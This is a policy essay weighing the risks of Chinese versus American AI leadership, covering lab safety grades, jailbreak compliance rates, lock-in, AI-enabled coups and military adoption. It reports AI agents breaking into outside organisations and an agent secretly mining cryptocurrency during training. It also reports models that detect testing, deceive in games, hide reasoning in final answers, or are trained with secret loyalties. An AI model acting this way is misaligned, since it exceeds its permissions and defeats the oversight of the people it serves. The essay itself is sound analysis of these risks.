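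Falsified statistics suggest that the problem is routine. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with growth in night-time light recorded by satellites, and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn 4 per cent into 5.4. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen and colleagues, found that Beijing's statisticians corrected inflated local figures fairly well until about 2008, after which the local figures got worse and the corrections didn't keep up. Beijing knew that local officials were inflating their figures but couldn't work out by how much. It should find AI easier to monitor than the output of thousands of counties, since there are only about a dozen leading laboratories, most of them in a few cities.

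Leaders of democracies hide bad news too. In a recorded interview in February 2020, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, while he was playing it down in public. Americans heard the recording seven months later.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems three days after it ended, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and had published a technical report by the end of August. By then METR had also published an independent investigation, in which it counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that went back to April.

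OpenAI did worse over its agents' intrusion into Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, which it reported late. It disclosed only in late September that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence that American companies are honest about accidents, because the victim had already spoken. An American company that wants to hide an incident has to worry that victims, journalists or its own staff will reveal it, and that may matter more than its principles.

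A Chinese laboratory has also voluntarily published an incident. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical paper by researchers connected to Alibaba, describes an agent that opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. The team found out after Alibaba's firewall raised alarms. This is evidence that Chinese researchers can write openly about loss of control, at least when the damage stays inside the company and embarrasses no official.

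Warning the public against the wishes of a company or the government would be harder. American laboratories have tried to discourage such warnings. OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take away the shares of former employees who criticised it, until reporters exposed the practice in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But an American employee can still go to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress. The index found no published whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and a Chinese researcher who needs permission to travel can't easily speak from abroad.

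Chinese rules favour reporting problems to the government. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on a huge number of computers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The foundation could then repair the flaw for everyone. China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

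Reporting upwards is faster when it works. A Chinese regulator convinced by a warning could stop a service that day, whereas an American whistleblower might persuade millions of people and still wait years for a law. But every official on the way up can block the message, while a whistleblower who goes to the press needs only one outlet to take up the story. To illustrate with invented numbers, a message that has to pass four officials, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, reaches the top 41 per cent of the time. If four outlets each have a 30 per cent chance of taking up the story and decide independently, which real newspapers don't fully do, it gets out 76 per cent of the time.

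Shih adds that Xi chairs many of the groups that decide policy, and nobody in them debates with him because the other members rank below him. Experts do reach the leadership, but interest groups choose which ones it meets. A laboratory that wanted to keep training could find a professor to say that the danger was exaggerated. An American laboratory could do the same, but in Washington other professors would publicly contradict the one it chose.

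### Safety practices in the laboratories

Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in the comparison, but others have reached similar conclusions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

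The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. The table gives the grades for the American and Chinese companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
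| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |

The best American companies are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, but even they got a D or D+ for existential safety, which includes plans to keep control of very advanced AI. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored above xAI. Because the index gives credit for publishing, it will underrate a company that tests carefully but keeps the results private. It can also overrate promises. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds.

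The index's harshest criticism of the Chinese companies is that they leave existential safety to the government, which a reviewer called "complete passivity". Asia Society also heard people at the Shanghai conference describe safety as a compliance duty for Chinese laboratories rather than a research priority of their own. If these laboratories do little more than the regulator requires, their missing safety tests are evidence about the regulator's priorities, which matters a great deal for SoerenMind's argument. The same compliance could help if Beijing's priorities changed, because one order might improve testing at every laboratory.

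Some of the gap may come from China's position in the race. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. A richer, leading Chinese laboratory might test more, but only if it wanted to. A lack of chips would not explain a failure to publish a whistleblowing policy, which requires no computing power.

State-backed institutions do more than the companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the frontier risks of current models for Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose earlier tests covered strategic deception, self-replication and autonomous AI research. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and only four better than that. But it anonymised most of the results it reported, according to *CAICT launches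 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Ding's newsletter. Customers and foreign researchers therefore can't easily find out which companies did badly, though regulators may know.

In November 2026 Z.ai responded to part of the criticism by publishing a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. It recommends stricter limits before release, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model afterwards. Its list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues' reason is that there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's parameters makes loss of control more likely than releasing it in closed form. They may be right about the likelihood, but they neglect that a developer can shut down a misbehaving closed model everywhere, whereas an open one will keep running on other people's machines.

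### What refusal tests measure

The most quoted comparison of the two countries' models comes from CAISI. According to Anthropic, it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous weapons-related requests far less often than American frontier models did.

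These results are bad news about misuse, and they also suggest a weakness in Chinese regulation. The filing standard includes a refusal test, yet a well-known jailbreak can still work on a model this often. Officials are probably checking how models answer ordinary users and paying much less attention to determined attackers.

The tests provide little evidence about the risk of AI takeover. They measure whether a model helps a person who asks for something harmful, while a takeover would begin with an AI doing something that nobody asked for. A model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe could still resist being shut down, and answering such requests doesn't show that a model has aims of its own. Poor refusals are still some evidence that a developer hasn't learned to shape its model's behaviour reliably, or hasn't tried very hard, and either would be worrying in a more capable system.

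The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies near the top of the safety rankings. This doesn't prove that their models are more dangerous than Chinese ones of equal ability, since both companies were running very capable agents on a large scale and eventually disclosed what happened. But good results on refusals didn't prevent those agents from acting outside their instructions.

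Tests closer to the takeover problem are less reassuring for both countries. Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers in late 2025 found the lowest overall risk in the GPT and Claude families. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that on MASK, a test of whether models are honest, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 and 30 per cent scored below 50. By May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if companies respond to the tests that journalists quote.

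Even these tests have a basic weakness, because a scheming model clever enough to be dangerous would try to pass them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

One objection to Chinese leadership is that political censorship could make AI takeover more likely. Chinese developers have to train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The models have usually learned the facts from their training data, so the censorship training rewards them for hiding or misstating what they know. A model that learned this as a general skill might later use it to deceive its developers.

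Some evidence supports the first half of this story. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited DeepSeek in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* and found that sensitive content often appeared in the model's reasoning but was missing or reworded in its final answer. Training a model to do this is a problem for researchers who monitor an AI's reasoning for signs of scheming, because they need its reasoning to match its actions.

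Narrow training can also change a model's general character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise the enslavement of humans in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of the behaviour seems to matter. A model trained to say it can't discuss Tiananmen probably learns something like American models' refusal to explain how to make drugs. Training it to state a falsehood as fact seems riskier.

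So far, Chinese models don't appear to be unusually deceptive. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game that tests how well models deceive one another, Claude 3.7 scored higher than GPT-4o, and both scored higher than every Chinese model in the comparison. In a later comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47 and 59 per cent. The models in LieCraft are old, and a low score may reflect less ability to deceive rather than less tendency to. Still, a large effect of censorship on deception would probably have shown up by now.

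A small effect could remain hidden because Chinese and American models differ in many other ways. Comparing two versions of the same model would be more informative. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Researchers could test the original and the retrained version for honesty on nonpolitical subjects.

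## What harm would the leader's political values do?

An AI that never deceives its developers still does what somebody wants, so the better alignment research goes, the more the outcome depends on who that is. Most Western arguments against Chinese leadership start from this premise, including Anthropic's *2028* paper, which describes two scenarios for that year.

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios. In the one it wants, the United States has the long lead that Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls will bring, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the one it fears, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, Beijing adopts AI faster in its economy and security services, and cheap Chinese systems spread abroad. The paper warns about Chinese leadership, but Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones in the second scenario, so it describes the harm from a close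 rival. Anthropic would also profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the same case at greater length. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Dictators need people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and people sometimes refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do this work and would not refuse.
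3. A repressive government with such AI could therefore stay in power permanently.
4. The CCP would use AI in this way, so it must not lead.

Amodei expects a repressive ruler to rely on four tools. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. AI companions that know a person for years could change that person's opinions, and an AI strategist could advise the ruler on how to use the other tools.

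### Do dictators depend on their enforcers?

Security forces have sometimes helped end a regime or a coup by not acting. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the East German security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But a single refusal may achieve nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army arrested him, and other officers carried out the order.

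Enforcers are also expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people. At that ratio China would need almost eight million.

AI can already do the reading part of police surveillance cheaply. If each of China's 1.4 billion people writes or says 5,000 recordable words a day, and a small model can read a million words for 15 cents, reading everything would cost about $1 million a day, or $380 million a year. The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that China spent about 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion) on domestic security in 2017. My figures for words and prices are worthless as forecasts, but even a cost a hundred times higher would fit within that budget. Arresting people is harder to automate because it has to be done physically, and no country has robots that could replace its police.

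A larger problem for the third premise is that protesters rarely remove dictators. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler who can identify every protester still has to fear his own generals. To be safe from them, he would need AI that could command the army in their place or watch them closely enough to stop any plot. Either would require a far more capable and trustworthy system than facial recognition.

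### What AI has done for the police so far

Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities have used facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company says these tools made repression possible on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. But Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in about a year from 2016 to 2017, so at that stage the technology was adding to the police rather than replacing them.

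*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched about 28,000 contracts between Chinese public security agencies and facial-recognition companies with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. Police bought more of the technology after quarters with more unrest in their district. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) led to 0.2 standard deviations more contracts. The effect was nearly 0.4 when measured using only the variation in unrest caused by the weather.

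Police buy facial recognition where people are already protesting, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this, the researchers again used the weather. An algorithm selected the conditions that make protests more likely from 18 weather variables, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies.

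Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence for the second premise, though on a small scale.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in only two of the four versions of the analysis that the researchers ran, and at 10 per cent in the other two. Districts with more facial recognition may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Beraja and colleagues found that the technology is useful to the police, which is far from showing that it could make a government's rule permanent. They say they don't believe that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

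Their other main result is that repression and innovation seem to have reinforced each other, at least in this one industry, which suggests that repression may not hold back Chinese AI. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including software for ordinary commercial customers, and were more likely to begin exporting. Police contracts can give companies both money and data.

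Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. After the change, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its enemies has to keep everyone reasonably content, and that it has less reason to be generous to everyone else once surveillance lets it pick those enemies out.

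### Could a government make its rule permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper on the research institute Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how lock-in might work. Institutions change because their leaders die, successors reinterpret the rules, insiders rebel and outsiders invade. AI could remove most of these causes. A ruler could store his goals in an AI system that understands what he meant and is harder to reinterpret than a written constitution. The state could keep many copies of the system, compare them to correct errors, and restart from the original if later versions drifted. If AI also did the work of officials and soldiers, no human insiders would be left to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, as long as no outsider was strong enough to destroy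 it.

Rulers can use AI to lock in their values only if alignment works extremely well. If the AI has goals of its own, they can't use it to preserve theirs, so a country can't suffer both AI takeover and lock-in by its rulers. Someone who thinks takeover is likely should worry less about permanent dictatorship.

The idea had less support before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, from a blog series that relied on the idea, called its own main discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives good reasons to think that permanence is possible, but there is little evidence on whether any real government would achieve it.

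China's history is one reason to doubt that a country's current political values predict its future ones. Within a century the country has had a nationalist dictatorship, agricultural communes and a famine that killed tens of millions, then market reforms that made it the world's second-largest economy. The Communist Party limited most families to one or two children for decades and now urges people to have more. Anyone who had predicted China's future in 1970 from Mao Zedong's values would have been badly wrong.

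But the change came after Mao died in September 1976. His successors arrested his closest allies within a month, and the reforms began two years later. If an AI system had kept enforcing Mao's instructions, the reforms might never have happened. Judging by this history, today's party line probably won't last under ordinary conditions, but AI could change those conditions. Xi Jinping is 73, so a succession could well come before or during the arrival of transformative AI, and the order could matter a great deal.

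The party's fear of usurpers also makes lock-in less likely. A leadership that insists on being able to switch AI off would be reluctant to build a system that nobody could switch off, even to protect its own legacy. A dying ruler might be more willing to build one than the colleagues who hoped to succeed him.

### How good would life be under permanent party rule?

Someone who cares only about total welfare might expect most people to live fairly well even if the CCP gained control of the whole future. Governments police speech because they fear losing power, so a government that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more criticism. AI could also help central planners avoid disasters like Mao's famine. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, people in China rated their lives at 5.9 out of 10, below Taiwan's 6.7 but above democratic Indonesia's 5.6.

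The weakest part of this argument is the hope that secure rulers would relax their control. Authoritarian governments have rarely done so, and the freedom to criticize is worth less when criticism can't change anything. A strict utilitarian might add that persecuting minorities would hardly affect total welfare, because almost everyone in a vast future population would belong to the majority. This reasoning is chilling, since the minorities would be small partly because the state had forced them to assimilate. For anyone who thinks that rights matter in themselves, the persecution matters just as much however large the future population is.

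Even on the utilitarian view, a fairly pleasant future could be far worse than the best one. People have gradually given more weight to the interests of women, slaves, foreigners and animals, and they may still be making terrible moral mistakes. If future societies include vast numbers of animals or conscious digital minds, how well they treat them could matter more than anything else. A pluralistic society seems more likely to discover and correct its mistakes, because people with strange moral ideas can argue for them in public. A party that controls debate would probably stop this correction early.

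Moral progress has also come from outside the West. In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone, more than two thousand years before Jeremy Bentham founded modern utilitarianism. China could also move faster than the West on some moral questions. Its 2022 agricultural plan supported research on meat grown from cells, while Florida and Alabama banned the sale of such meat in 2024.

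The better evidence against the party is how it treats people who take moral ideas further than it wants. In 2018, students from elite Chinese universities went to Shenzhen to support factory workers who were trying to form a union. The students were Marxists and quoted the party's own doctrine. Police detained dozens of them and their supporters.

The main reason to accept the political harm of Chinese leadership would be that centralised AI development made the transition safer. It is doubtful that it would, and any safety gain is probably too small to make up for the harm. China starts from behind, so any lead it took would probably be narrow, with American companies close enough to keep up the pressure to race.

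### Would a communist state share the wealth?

If AI replaces most workers, people will depend on whoever owns the machines. A communist party might seem more likely than American shareholders to share the proceeds. One commenter under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, expects this and considers fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than free speech. China can also point out that about 800 million of its people have escaped extreme poverty since its economic reforms began.

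Most of that came from growth, however, rather than redistribution. Another commenter in the discussion believes Xi is sincerely interested in equality but points out that he opposes what he calls "welfarism". During downturns, his government has preferred supporting industry to giving households money. The public pension for farmers and others without formal jobs averaged little more than 200 yuan ($30) a month in 2023. Xu's results are worrying here too, because they suggest surveillance makes it easier for local governments to spend less on the public.

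America's record of sharing wealth is also discouraging. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that how a country shares its wealth now suggests how it would share the wealth from AI, and predicts an American oligarchy. In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded payments to parents, and child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent on the Census Bureau's broader measure. The expansion lapsed, and child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent the next year.

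That episode shows how quickly the United States can redistribute money and how easily it stops. American voters who had lost their jobs to AI could at least remove a government that left them poor, as long as their votes still counted. Chinese citizens would have to rely on the party's ideology or its fear of unrest, and automated repression would weaken that fear. Present policy gives little reason to expect China to be more generous.

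### Could the United States concentrate power too?

The hope that voters would protect themselves depends on the United States staying a democracy. For 2024, the American organisation Freedom House gave the United States 84 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and China 9. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, scored them 0.75 and 0.04 on its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. These scores describe the year before Donald Trump returned to office. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. That was a steep fall for three months, but the gap between the two countries remained very large.

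Democratic institutions could also fail suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement removes somebody who might have refused an illegal order.
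- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to work normally. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and the army later buys them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government use the strongest model before anyone else has one like it. It helps them to plan a takeover, break into computers and design weapons.

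Suggested defences include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. The first could make AI a better safeguard than human soldiers. Soldiers disagree, so a plotter can look for the ones who will obey, whereas copies of the same model would probably all refuse. But if the model had instead been trained to obey, all the copies would help the plotter.

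Amodei takes the danger at home seriously, ranking democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, after the CCP, and AI companies fourth. He worries that a handful of people could get around the usual safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. He also sees a gap in American law, which would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could now sort through them and estimate each citizen's loyalty.

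The same methods could work in China, where a faction might use a model secretly loyal to it against Xi. But a Chinese ruler already commands the army, the courts and the press, while an American plotter would still have to defeat or capture them. An American seizure of power therefore seems less likely than continued one-party rule in China. It would be especially dangerous, though, if the United States had a long lead, because no foreign rival would be strong enough to resist whoever had seized power.

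### Whose values would the system serve?

People who compare "Chinese values" with "American values" often mix up three things: what the population believes, what the government wants, and what the company that builds the AI puts into it. Taiwan shows how independent the first two can be. It shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage, yet Freedom House scored its freedom at 94 out of 100 for 2024, ten points above the United States. People who object to Chinese leadership in AI mostly object to the Chinese Communist Party.

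The American state is also different from the government of the day, which changes often, as a commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* points out. Another commenter replies, in effect, that this distinction may not help, because if AGI arrived next year, control would go to whoever was in office then, and politicians who have reached the top are unusually fond of power.

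In China the state's values take priority in models offered to the public, because the filing standard requires tests for them. American companies have more freedom, and their models don't necessarily reflect the values of ordinary Americans. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects.

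Governments may also override company rules once they decide that AI is essential to their power. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, though the order didn't cover models sold to other customers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* would rather trust the heads of AI companies than the CCP, but the post's author can't imagine Washington leaving those executives in charge of superintelligence.

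An advanced Chinese system would very probably serve the party leadership. An American one would at first serve its developer within the law, and later perhaps the president. The American arrangement is better mainly because more people could obstruct an abuse, and that advantage shrinks if the US government merges the developers or takes them over.

### Which harms depend on lock-in?

The harms in this debate need very different things to go wrong. The table separates them.

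| Harm | Does it need lock-in? | Does it need one country to dominate the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper surveillance and repression in China | No | No |
| Permanent party rule in China | Yes | No |
| Permanent party rule everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| An end to moral progress everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| A seizure of power in the United States | No, but lock-in could make it permanent | No |

The first two of the four premises hold to some degree even without lock-in. The third is that lock-in will happen, and the fourth is urgent mostly because of the third. Amodei adds that several powers could each repress their own people without any of them conquering the others. This matters for SoerenMind's argument because permanent dictatorship inside China would then be possible even in a multipolar world.

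In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes three things people mean by a Chinese victory in AI. China might overthrow Western governments, its wealth and prestige might lead other countries to copy its system, or its own government might become impossible to overthrow. Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded and reads Amodei as unusually open about fearing the third.

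Who leads in AI may not matter much inside China. The police don't need the world's best model to read messages or recognise faces, and if China were six months behind, it could automate the same repression six months later. Amodei himself writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. An American lead would delay that outcome, but prevent it only if the United States used the lead to weaken the Communist Party or force it to change.

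Amodei hopes for a coalition of democracies with predominant AI, which he writes could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But if Beijing believes that an American victory would threaten its survival, it will be very hostile and more willing to gamble on an unsafe system. The policy that offers the most hope of freeing people in China from automated repression could therefore also increase the risk of AI takeover for everyone.

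## How would the leader use advanced AI in war?

Amodei hopes democracies could contain autocracies. That would take military power, and a better AI model adds none until soldiers can use it. Anthropic argues in *2028* that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government controlling it can field that ability "in weeks, not years".

Jeffrey Ding replies in ChinAI that general-purpose technologies, which end up in almost every industry, don't spread that fast. He studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it mattered more in communications, transport and logistics than in new weapons. Anthropic took its "weeks" from a discussion of Ukraine, where a cycle of developing and testing weapons now takes only weeks. Ding thinks people exaggerate AI's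 role in drones.

### How fast does a lead become military power?

A military can use a single new capability in battle much sooner than it can spread a technology through its forces. The United States bombed Hiroshima 21 days after the first nuclear test, but it had already spent months preparing aircraft and crews for that one weapon. Militaries usually haven't made such preparations for a new AI model. How long they take to use it depends on what else they have to change. The last column of the table below is my rough judgement.

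| Use of a new model | What else has to change | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Little, for a unit that already hacks | Weeks |
| Sorting intelligence and drafting plans | Secure networks, data, staff training | Months |
| Coordinating drone swarms | Aircraft, radios, field tests, tactics | Years |
| Tracking submarines across an ocean | Large numbers of new sensors | A decade or more |

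The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's Claude models provides some evidence on the second row. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the models from its systems within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven, a system that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets, had moved months earlier. So in a military that already used language models, replacing one with another took around six months overall, and less where the need was most urgent.

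A government that has a model may also fail to use it well. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

The country that develops an AI capability first may not be the first to put it to military use. If American models were six months ahead, but the Pentagon took nine months longer than the PLA to put an equivalent model to use, the PLA would have the capability three months earlier.

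Ding doubts that China would adopt faster. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that its military is well behind America's at sharing technology, facilities and staff with civilian industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives some reason to think this is changing. It reports that China's big defence companies have struggled with AI, so the PLA increasingly buys from commercial firms and has a wider range of AI suppliers.

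A reader commenting on Ding's article objects that he is too dismissive of AI speeding up its own development. Ding does consider this briefly. He describes an OpenAI team of three engineers that built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and the engineers had to redesign their jobs around supervising agents. An army would need much longer to make such changes.

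That is convincing for an army but less so for a hacking unit, which may not be much bigger than OpenAI's team. History is also a weaker guide if AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption by rewriting old software, training staff and running simulated tests. Anthropic is probably right about hacking but too hasty about swarms, because factories and field trials would still take time.

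The disagreement affects how to judge chip controls. Ding argues that if AI won't affect national power for ten years or more, the benefit of a short-term lead shrinks and the growth of China's own chip industry becomes a bigger drawback of the controls.

### What the two militaries are doing now

The best public evidence about the PLA comes from what it tries to buy. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Most budgets were small, the deadlines were often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to have been experimenting widely rather than equipping its main forces.

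It also wants AI to advise commanders, partly because it worries about the quality of its officers. This is risky because officers with poor judgement are less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

The PLA became interested in DeepSeek soon after the company's R1 model made it famous in January 2025. That March, a military unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range (a network for practising attacks and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for psychological warfare, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. If suppliers met the usual deadlines, the PLA could have had prototypes within about nine months of R1's release. That would be faster than Ding's history suggests but slower than Anthropic's "weeks".

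The counts of Chinese tenders that mention DeepSeek or Qwen are small. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation, counted a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that asked for DeepSeek-based tools, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

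A tender also shows only what a unit wanted. In November 2026 two US House committees reported more such purchases, including a request for Zhipu's models on a military office network. They also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. But they identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). None of these studies includes classified purchases, so the PLA may be further along than they suggest.

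Drone swarms may depend more on factories than on AI models. Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how engineers at a Chinese military-linked university taught defending drones to pick out the weakest attacker, as hawks do. In a five-on-five test, the defenders destroyed every attacker in 5.3 seconds. Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, while American ones make tens of thousands at much higher prices. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the state-owned defence company CETC says China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, but that even CETC warned that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat.

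The American military appears to be ahead on language models. According to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon used it for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. The Pentagon now uses OpenAI's and xAI's models as well. But China gets some of the benefit of an American lead. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

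### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to accept "all lawful" uses and kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formalized the supply-chain designation on 3 March 2026. The designation also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

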